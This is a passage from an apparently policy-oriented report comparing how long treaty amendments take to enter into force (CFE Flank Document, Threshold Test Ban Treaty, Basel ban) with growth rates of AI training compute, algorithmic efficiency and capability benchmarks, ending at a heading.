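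The parties settled the dispute with the Flank Document, which made the zone smaller without changing the limits inside it. They adopted it on 31 May 1996 after more than two years of talks. All 30 had to approve it by 15 May 1997, or the deal would go back for review, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). By the end of April 1997, only 16 had done so.

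The other 14 approved the document in the first half of May. *Final document of the first conference*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 11 approvals in the last three days, including those of Russia and the United States on 14 May and of Azerbaijan, Moldova, Portugal and Ukraine on the day of the deadline. President Bill Clinton had sent the document to the Senate only on 7 April. The senators approved it unanimously five weeks later but attached conditions, including an unrelated one about the ABM Treaty.

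The ozone amendments also had target dates, and governments missed most of them. The difference may be that missing an ozone target only postponed entry into force, while missing the Flank Document's deadline would have reopened the bargain. The parties also set interim terms that gave Russia a reason to want the process finished. From the day of adoption, Russia promised not to add to its forces in the old zone and the parties provisionally applied the new inspection and reporting rules, but the smaller zone that Russia wanted had to wait for all 30 approvals.

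In Istanbul in November 1999, the same 30 states signed the Adaptation Agreement, which would have replaced the Cold War limits on two blocs with limits for each country. It too needed every party's ratification. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force.

The dispute dates back to at least 1997, when Georgia and Moldova approved the Flank Document and both declared that it gave no country a right to keep troops on another's territory. The U.S. Senate made a similar point in its conditions. Governments then recorded their objections and approved the text anyway, but after 1999 they used ratification as leverage. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty and the Flank Document from 12 December 2007. The United States, the United Kingdom and others objected that the treaty did not allow this.

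The two CFE amendments suggest that a small group can ratify quickly when each member wants the result and fears the alternative. But when every member must ratify an agreement, any one of them can block it, whether the agreement is between two states or among 30.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM protocol and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on the same day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the U.S. State Department's diplomatic papers. Although the two agreements had the same parties, the ABM protocol entered into force after 1.9 years and the test ban after 16.4. An important difference was that satellites could photograph a missile-defence site, whereas a government had to estimate the force of another country's underground explosion from shaking in the ground, often thousands of kilometres away.

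The treaty banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It is the closest in form to a compute threshold of the instruments in the table, since it set one number above which a rule applied. The limit was a real constraint, as the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above it between 1972 and 1976, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American negotiating team.

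Negotiating the text took five weeks, though the American delegation had flown to Moscow in 1974 expecting a few days of technical discussions. After arguing in formal meetings, scientists from both sides agreed that each country would give the other data on the rock at its test sites and the actual force of some earlier explosions, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. The leaders chose the 150-kiloton limit at the summit.

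The negotiators could not work out in time how to tell weapon tests from the nuclear explosions the Soviet Union used for civil engineering, including excavation and putting out oil well fires. Ifft and two other negotiators, one of them Soviet, agreed to recommend a separate treaty for peaceful explosions, and both governments accepted. The second treaty avoided having to judge intent by treating any explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful.

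Splitting the problem in two got the first treaty signed, but it also caused the first part of the delay, because the U.S. government held the test ban back until the companion treaty was ready. The leaders signed the companion treaty on 28 May 1976, and the president sent both to the Senate on 29 July, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate therefore could not begin considering the test ban until more than two years after it was signed.

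### Observing a limit without the means to check it

The treaty was not yet in force on 31 March 1976, when its 150-kiloton limit was due to apply. That day the White House announced that the United States did not intend to test above the limit. The Soviet government made a matching statement a day later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 5117 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The two governments followed the treaty's central rule for more than 14 years without ratifying it.

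Doubts about compliance arose within months. After the treaties went to the Senate, Washington privately confirmed to Moscow that it would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. It added that Soviet tests on 4 and 29 July might have exceeded 150 kilotons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*.

Neither side could settle such doubts, because the 1976 statements covered only the limit. The two governments were to begin exchanging geological and test data when they exchanged their instruments of ratification. Critics in the United States opposed ratification because they believed that the Soviet Union was cheating, but without ratification the United States would not receive the data that would have helped to test this belief.

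The uncertainty was large enough to support either view. The same seismic signal can come from a larger or a smaller explosion, depending on the type of rock and how much water it holds. The negotiators knew this and had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. But this understanding helped little when nobody could tell whether a breach was slight or had happened at all. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, treated Soviet violations as fact.

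British seismologists were less sure. Their method accounted better for the hard rock at the Soviet test site and gave lower estimates than the American one. Specialists argued for years before accepting that the British figures were more accurate. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever broke the limit, and that the United States may sometimes have exceeded it by accident.

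### New protocols and a quick ratification

In 1986 President Ronald Reagan told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States would negotiate further limits on testing if the two sides first fixed the verification rules in the two treaties. Gorbachev agreed, and talks began in November 1987.

The new rules relied less on distant instruments. For any test with a planned force above 50 kilotons, the other side could drill a second hole close to the explosive and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled upwards, and the speed at which it did so indicated the explosion's power. The other side could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons and record certain tests at three seismic stations inside the testing country.

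The governments tried the cable method before agreeing to rely on it. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes ratification to the success of these experiments.

The two sides agreed on the new protocols in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it entered into force on 11 December, together with the treaty on peaceful explosions. The protocols took about six months to go from agreement to entry into force, but the negotiations before that had lasted more than two and a half years. The whole process took three years, after a decade without progress on either treaty.

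Politics had held up the treaty as well as verification, and by 1990 the politics had changed. The Cold War was ending, and Gorbachev was far more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit foreign inspectors. The treaty had also lacked support in the United States. Supporters of nuclear testing saw it as a step towards a complete ban, while many supporters of a complete ban saw it as a distraction. Some opponents may have used verification as a convenient reason to resist a treaty they disliked anyway. These causes are hard to separate with a single case. But the old verification rules gave opponents an argument that scientists could not refute, and the Senate approved the treaty with no votes against after new rules replaced the old ones.

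The delay mainly affected verification, since both countries had said they would observe the limit from 1976. The new inspection system came too late to be of much use. Soviet teams measured two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never measured a Soviet test under the treaty, because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991, less than a year after the treaty entered into force.

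## Why do some amendments take two years and others more than twenty?

The ratification threshold separates the fast amendments from the slow ones almost completely. Of the 18 amendments in the earlier tables, seven needed only 20 ratifications, and all seven entered into force within 2.6 years. Another seven needed ratification by two thirds or three quarters of the parties. Six of these took between 8.1 and 30.6 years, and the change to the IAEA's board is still pending after more than 26 years. The other four initially needed ratification by every party. Two entered into force within two years, the data-protection protocol is pending, and the Adaptation Agreement failed.

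Governments may choose a low threshold for changes that most of them already support, and that support would then explain some of the speed. But a high threshold would slow an amendment even if every government were equally willing to ratify it.

### How the wait grows with the threshold

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, and each one that has not yet ratified an amendment has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. After t years, about 100 × 0.9^t parties have still not ratified. A share s of the parties will therefore have ratified after

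t = ln(1 − s) / ln 0.9

The table shows the result for three thresholds, then for the same thresholds if 20 parties never ratify. The 10 per cent rate is invented for illustration.

| Ratifications needed, out of 100 parties | Wait if all 100 are willing | Wait if 20 never ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 67 | 10.5 years | 17.2 years |
| 75 | 13.2 years | 26.3 years |

Raising the threshold from 20 ratifications to 75, less than four times as many, makes the wait about six times as long. Ratifications arrive more slowly each year because fewer states are left that could ratify. Refusals hardly affect the wait for 20 ratifications but double the wait for 75. If 26 parties refused, the amendment could never reach 75.

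The Basel ban on waste exports was similar. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of transboundary Movements* lists Cyprus as the twentieth country to ratify, on 7 July 2000. With a threshold of 20 and the same ninety-day wait, the ban would have entered into force about five years after adoption instead of 24. The Aarhus amendment and the IAEA board amendment also passed 20 ratifications within about five years. But a lower threshold would not have persuaded any reluctant exporter to ratify, so the Basel ban would have started earlier but with far fewer countries bound by it.

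The threshold also determines how many states it takes to block an amendment by not ratifying it. The Kigali Amendment needed 20 of the Montreal Protocol's 197 parties, so blocking it would have taken 178. Blocking the Basel ban would have taken 22 of the 87 original parties.

### A requirement that rises while states ratify

A threshold set as a share of the parties at adoption stays the same, as a fixed number does, but ratifications by states that join later don't count toward it. If the threshold is a share of the current parties, those ratifications count, but the number required rises as states join. With a three-quarters threshold, every four new parties add three to the number required, so new parties bring the amendment closer to entry into force only if more than three quarters of them ratify it.

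The 2005 amendment on nuclear material needed ratification by two thirds of the convention's parties, and the number required rose as more states joined. The IAEA counted 152 parties in 2016, so the amendment needed 102 ratifications. If the convention had 110 parties in 2005, for example, 74 would have been enough then, and the later growth in membership would have added 28.

In June 2014 the amendment was still 18 ratifications short. The IAEA's legal adviser, Peri Johnson, said that people had once considered the required number "insurmountable", according to a news item reproduced in Kearney's *Securing Nuclear Materials* (2014). Even at the end, governments disagreed about how many were needed. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016) listed 153 parties and 102 ratifications on 1 April 2016 and stated that two more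 were necessary, although the required two thirds of 153 is 102. A week later, the IAEA counted Nicaragua's ratification as the 102nd and treated the threshold as met.

### The Basel counting dispute

The parties to the Basel Convention argued for years about how to calculate the share of parties that must ratify an amendment. According to the Basel Convention's *Amendments*, Article 17 requires ratification by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them" before an amendment enters into force. Taken literally, this is circular, because it counts the parties that accepted an amendment as a share of those same parties, and the clause gives no other total from which to calculate the three quarters.

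The convention's secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs for advice. The office replied in a memorandum of 8 March 2004 that the clause was ambiguous, so the Secretary-General's usual practice of counting all current parties applied. It called this the "current time approach". The convention then had 159 parties, so the ban needed 120 ratifications. But in 2007 the office said that the depositary would follow a different reading if the parties formally agreed on one, according to extracts published by the Basel Convention secretariat.

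The alternative was a "fixed time approach", which required ratification by three quarters of the countries that were parties in September 1995. The Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment* accuses opponents of the ban of promoting the current-time count to block it. This has some support, since Japan, Australia and New Zealand all preferred that count and none has ratified the ban. But the current-time count was also the UN's normal practice, so the legal argument for it was not just a pretext.

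The parties settled the question in Cartagena, Colombia, on 21 October 2011. The European Union, Colombia, Egypt and Iraq had spoken in favour of the fixed-time approach, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 October 2011* (2011). Japan and Australia accepted it for this treaty only. Decision BC-10/3, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, requires ratification by three quarters of "those parties that were parties at the time of the adoption", so those states counted whether or not they had attended or voted in 1995.

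Some confusion remained about how many ratifications were required. The Centre for Science and Environment's *178 countries agree to ban exports of toxic wastes to developing countries* put the requirement at 68 of 90 parties and estimated that the remaining 17 ratifications would take two or three years. The secretariat later gave the requirement as 66 of 87, and the last ratification needed took almost eight years.

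The fixed-time decision made a large difference. The next table shows what the current-time approach would have required. Party numbers come from the convention's secretariat and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the 2026 figure comes from the BRS Conventions' *UN Basel Convention Working Group Advances Global Action on Hazardous Waste*.

| Date | Parties to the convention | Three quarters of current parties | Ratifications of the ban | Shortfall |
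|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 159 | 120 | 44 | 76 |
| October 2011 | 178 | 134 | 71 | 63 |
| December 2019 | 187 | 141 | 98 | 43 |
| Mid-2026 | 191 | 144 | 104 | 40 |

Under the current-time approach, the ban would still not be in force more than 30 years after its adoption. Six more parties have ratified it since the end of 2019, but four new parties have raised the number of ratifications required by three, so the shortfall has shrunk by only three.

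The fixed-time approach also caused delay, because it excluded ratifications from newer members. If the parties had set the number at 66 but let any country count towards it, Kenya's ratification on 9 September 2009 would have been enough, almost exactly ten years before Croatia's.

### What holds governments up at home

A threshold determines how many governments must ratify, but not how quickly each one acts. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied the domestic side of ratification using 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, which protect investors from each country in the other, signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. These treaties have similar terms and all need two ratifications, so differences in wording or threshold cannot explain much of the variation in delay. About half entered into force within two years of signing, but at the end of 2005 a quarter of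 all signed investment treaties were still not in force.

Haftel and Thompson used a survival model, which estimates a treaty's chance of entering into force in a given month if it has not already done so. They scored each country's formal requirements for ratification from 0, where the government can ratify without asking the legislature, to 3, where it needs more than a simple majority in at least one chamber. They gave each treaty the higher of its two countries' scores, assuming that the slower country determines the date.

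Legislative approval requirements had a large effect. When a treaty's score for these requirements was one standard deviation above average, its monthly chance of entering into force was more than 25 per cent lower. A score of 2 means a simple majority in each of two chambers, and the United States scores 3. The model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of 0 would be in force within five years, but only about half of those with a score of 2.

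Treaties also tended to take longer to enter into force when more bodies could block government policy, including courts and regional governments with no formal vote on the treaty. A score one standard deviation above average on this measure lowered the monthly chance of entry into force by about 8 per cent. Haftel and Thompson predicted that about 50 per cent of treaties would be in force within five years when these constraints were weak, and about 25 per cent when they were strong. This gap is much bigger than an 8 per cent effect would normally produce, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

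Treaties between two countries entered into force somewhat faster when the smaller economy was larger, when both countries had a good record of ratifying what they signed, and when they were allies. Each factor made a difference of around 10 per cent. Economic size probably matters because ratification takes staff and legal expertise, which small governments may lack. Canada, for instance, spent $720,000 from 2011 on workshops and other help for countries carrying out the nuclear material amendment, according to UN News.

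These estimates don't transfer directly to amendments of large treaties. Governments usually avoid signing an investment treaty they expect their legislature to reject, but a large conference can adopt an amendment by vote over a government's objections. Haftel and Thompson also note that leaders may sign a treaty with many parties without intending to ratify it. If they expect other states to hold back too, they can take credit for signing and avoid blame for keeping the treaty out of force. Other leaders may delay ratification to bargain with the states that ratified early.

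Some governments must also change their domestic law before they ratify. A common view is that the United States cannot join the Basel Convention until Congress passes new legislation. Some American lawyers dispute this and argue that federal agencies already have enough authority. If they are right, a mistaken belief about the law has helped to keep the country out. Delays also occur when no new legislation is needed, as with the Montreal Amendment, which President Clinton took two years to send to the Senate.

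Low priority can delay an amendment that hardly anyone opposes. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material Enters into Force* (2016), ratification of the nuclear material amendment was slow until President Barack Obama launched a nuclear security campaign in 2009 and a series of summits followed. The United States did not deposit its own ratification until 31 July 2015, ten years after the amendment was adopted and six years after the campaign began.

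Industries that expect to lose from a treaty can also delay it. The Basel Action Network describes a vocal industrial lobby against the waste ban in 1995, but it campaigns for the ban, so it is not a neutral source. Haftel and Thompson give the example of a 1992 investment treaty between the United States and Russia. The U.S. Senate approved it quickly, but Russia's oil lobby opposed it in parliament, and Russia had still not ratified it almost 20 years later.

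Delay can also lead to more delay, because the longer an amendment waits, the more time governments have to find reasons against it. Ye (2016), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, argues that governments keep reassessing an investment treaty after they sign it, and that they see its costs more clearly when investors bring claims against other countries. Such reassessment may partly explain why early momentum so often fades, though the thresholds for entry into force would cause some slowing anyway.

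### Most amendment rules protect the power to refuse

States usually write amendment rules that let each of them refuse a change, so the slow cases result from deliberate choices. Political scientists examined 691 environmental agreements signed by three or more states between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment provisions in 335 (48.5 per cent). The rest fall back on the default rules of the Vienna Convention.

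The 335 agreements contain 491 amendment procedures, because many treaties have one for the main text and another for technical annexes. The researchers sorted the procedures into four groups.

| Family | Usual rule for adoption | Whom the amendment binds | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | All must agree, and all must then ratify | Every party | About 33% | 8 | 0.87 |
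| Soft veto | All must agree | Only parties that accept it | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A majority is enough | Only parties that accept it | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | A majority is enough | Every party that stays in the treaty | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

An Arctic agreement on oil spills has a hard veto, which means an amendment enters into force only after every party has consented. The treaty on plant genetic resources has a soft veto. Its members adopt amendments by consensus, but two thirds of them can then bring an amendment into force among themselves. The UN climate convention has a soft majority procedure, which lets members adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The tropical timber agreement has a hard majority procedure, under which a member that does not ratify in time loses its membership.

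The two veto families account for 54 per cent of the procedures. Under soft-majority rules, a state cannot block an amendment for everyone else, but it can still decline to be bound. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state that neither accepted an amendment nor left the treaty, and most of those cover narrow or minor matters.

A few states opting out of an amendment can keep the old text in force between many of a treaty's parties. A treaty among six states creates obligations between 15 pairs of states. If one state rejects an amendment, the old text still governs five of those pairs, and if two reject it, the old text governs nine.

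More treaties now have amendment rules, but the rules have not become more flexible. Up to the end of the 1960s, about a third of new environmental agreements had amendment rules, compared with almost 70 per cent by the early 2000s. The mix of rule families stayed much the same. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have a hard veto. Treaties that include China tend to have soft majorities, partly because China mainly joins large agreements, where such rules are more common.

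The last column of the table measures how often states amend a treaty, not how quickly an amendment enters into force. The Basel ban took 24.2 years under a soft-majority rule, while the Flank Document on conventional forces took one year even though all 30 parties had to approve it. Slow ratification can lead to more amendments. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental agreements and found that states changed a treaty more often when fewer countries than expected had ratified it. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which China and India at first refused to join because it did not offer developing countries money or technology. The London Amendment then created a fund for developing countries.

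### The median delay, with and without pending amendments

Fifteen of the 18 amendments in the earlier tables have entered into force, and their median delay is 2.4 years. A median can also include a pending amendment, because we only need to know that it belongs in the slower half.

| Amendments included | Number | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Completed only | 15 | 2.4 years |
| Completed and pending | 17 | 2.6 years |
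| Completed, pending and failed | 18 | 5.3 years |
| Threshold of 20 ratifications | 7 | 2.2 years |
| Threshold of two thirds or three quarters, including one pending | 7 | 19.9 years |

The median doubles when the failed Adaptation Agreement is included, because the midpoint then falls in the gap between 2.6 and 8.1 years. Other reasonable choices change it just as much. Counting the five ozone-treaty amendments as one case would raise the median for completed amendments from 2.4 to 8.1 years. A more reliable summary is that half of the 18 amendments entered into force within three years, and the other half took more than eight years, are still pending or failed.

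Leaving out pending amendments can hide every slow case. By the end of 2012, eight of the amendments in these tables had entered into force, after a median of 2.1 years and a maximum of 2.6. The six that eventually took more than eight years were all still pending. Someone using only those eight to predict when the Basel ban would enter into force would have said 1997 or 1998.

These 18 amendments are not a random sample, and some are well known because they were unusually slow. A larger list from Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on intellectual property, covers 50 agreements. Most are whole treaties, and all have a fixed ratification threshold. The median delay is 3.6 years for the intellectual property agreements and 1.9 years for the rest. The list gives a mean of 3.4 years for the second group, but it dates the landmine ban's entry into force to 2009 instead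 of 1999. With the correct date, the mean is 2.9 years.

That list's averages also exclude agreements not yet in force, including one from 1989, so they are probably too low. The list supports the finding that agreements with a small fixed threshold usually enter into force within a few years. But it includes no agreements that needed two thirds or three quarters of a large membership, so the evidence for delays of a decade or more under such thresholds still comes from only seven amendments.

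## How fast are training compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability growing?

Since 2020, developers have increased the compute used to train the largest language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about fivefold a year. Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from 1.3 times to about 60 times, largely because researchers count different things. Capability has no natural unit, but progress on two well-known measures sped up around 2024, when developers began training models to reason through a problem before answering.

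### Training compute

The fivefold figure comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. It is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the compute used to train the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, researchers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

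training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. When these counts aren't known, researchers estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

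These numbers are least certain for the newest models, because leading developers rarely publish any of them. In November 2026, OpenAI released a chart of its models' progress that didn't show training compute, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for a version that did. Training compute also doesn't always grow from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

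The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while, because a developer can give one training run a larger share of the chips or let it run longer. But if training compute grows 5 times a year and chip capacity grows 2.5 times, the largest run's share of capacity doubles every year. If that share were 3 per cent today, it would be 96 per cent in five years, leaving almost nothing for other developers or for the people using the models.

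Cost also limits the growth in compute. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate, so most of the growth has come from spending more. If costs keep rising at that pace, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 billion in two years and $150 billion in four.

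A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The largest in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, though developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

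Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030. That is plausible if the largest runs still use a small share of the world's chips. But fivefold growth could not last through a ten-year treaty delay unless chip production sped up a great deal, because training compute can eventually grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers choose a test score, find the model that has reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line to the results:

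log₁₀ C = a − r × t

Here C is the compute needed, t is the time in years, and a and r are constants estimated from the data. Algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 10^r each year. If reaching a given score took 10^25 FLOP at first and 10^24 FLOP two years later, r is 0.5 and efficiency has grown by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

This method measures catch-up, meaning how much compute developers need to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. It does not show how much newer training methods improve the best models of the day, often called the frontier. To measure that, researchers would need to know how well a model trained with an old method and today's compute would perform. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers train smaller ones with the old method and extrapolate.

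Developers who are catching up probably progress faster than those at the frontier, because they know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, was that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. It covered 2012 to 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. The estimate also focused on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put far more effort into the later stages, known as post-training, so the estimate no longer covers much of what they do. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the yearly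 factor was about four.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another approach. They placed AI models and benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, on a single numerical scale. They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

In this formula, k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose b rises by 5 points a year. If k is 10, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10^(5/10), or 3.2, each year. If k is 5, it falls by a factor of 10. The yearly fall depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from just 12 models in Meta's Llama series. In an appendix, they also fitted the fall in compute directly and got yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they considered those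 results unreliable.

### The dispute over catch-up

In the MIRI analysis, Aaron Scher applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each capability level. The median line showed efficiency growing 16-fold per year, while a mean weighted towards the levels he trusted most was almost 60-fold. He forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

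Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would grow about 40-fold.

Critics objected that Scher's results were too scattered to trust. The estimates ranged from about 2 times a year at one capability level to 30,000 at another. The method also relies on the model with the least training compute at each level, so underestimating one model's compute can distort the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200 times a year because of such errors. One critic suspected that two models with unusually high training compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. But when Scher removed them, the mean fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew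 that objection.

How much of this counts as efficiency is also debatable. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks. Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. And a small model that learned from a larger one seems to have needed little compute partly because its total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

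The two sides disagreed more about the method than about their forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. His critic predicted it would fall about 13-fold.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Some researchers think efficiency at the frontier has grown much more slowly than even the threefold estimate suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that better core learning methods have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. That estimate excludes the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. The essay draws on work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that five other widely used improvements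 together raised efficiency less than 1.5-fold.

The essay attributes the higher estimates to methods that help large models more than small ones. Suppose the Transformer is twice as efficient as the older design in a small model and 20 times as efficient in a large one. If developers switched to it in 2018 and then only built larger models, the usual calculation would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, although nobody had improved the method since. The author also suspects that Amodei's figure includes engineering work that keeps larger groups of chips running well, which growth in compute already reflects.

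As a check, the author uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. The author roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to better data, methods and engineering. The factor of 100 works out to about 1.9 times a year, even though it includes better data.

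Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found almost the same rate through experiments. They took published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

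But models this small may be a poor guide to the largest ones, which use at least a million times more compute. Patel and Han think careful data selection matters less for large models. They also argue that better methods helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since training at that scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory. Experiments with 10^19 FLOP would miss most of that benefit, along with any methods the leading companies keep secret.

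The table shows that the estimates differ mainly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning methods since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Public data and methods, in very small models | 1.9 times |
| Ho and others (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
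| Ho and colleagues, appendix | Catch-up | 10 times (from 2 to 400) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, including post-training and distillation | 16 times |
| MIRI, weighted mean | The same | Almost 60 times |

The low estimates leave out most of what makes catching up fast, including distillation and reasoning. The high ones partly count compute as saved when it has only moved elsewhere, such as from training to answering questions. Threefold is a reasonable figure for efficiency gains at the frontier, and 16-fold for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. But if much of the frontier gain depends on scale, it would slow once developers stopped building larger models.

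### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which often happens within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on the kind of scale Ho and colleagues developed. Some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, and their scores link the two, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

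The index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models that set a record on release, starting in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among record-setting models without reasoning. Epoch AI estimated these rates by fitting a straight line to each group, using 13 reasoning models and 10 others. Fourteen points is the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and its reasoning model o1, from that December.

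The trend line for reasoning models ends in June 2026. Extending it to mid-September gives a score of about 166, the same score Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra that month. The match is encouraging, but the 90 per cent prediction range was wide, from 162 to 171.

The main doubt about the index is that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and requiring results from at least four benchmarks for each model. The points also have no absolute meaning, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. It therefore makes sense to add up yearly gains but not to compound them like growth in compute.

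It is also unclear whether the speed-up will happen again. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts by a pseudonymous AI writer, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single speed-up when it adopted large-scale training for reasoning. In that case, progress could continue at 14 points a year without speeding up further.

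### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. A result of two hours means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

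By early 2026 this task length was growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024 it had grown about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months.

The faster rate may not last. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. Developers at first used only a small share of their compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of that compute.

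Task length is also becoming harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November. Testing the best models requires very long tasks, and timing people on work that takes days or weeks is slow and expensive. Doubling times are therefore less certain for the newest models than for older ones.

Test results can also overstate how useful a model's work is. METR's *Notes* describes a study of code that recent AI models wrote and that passed automated tests. The people who maintained the software would have rejected about half of it. This affects estimates of how capable models are at a given time more than estimates of how fast they improve, unless the gap between passing a test and doing useful work is changing.

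### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

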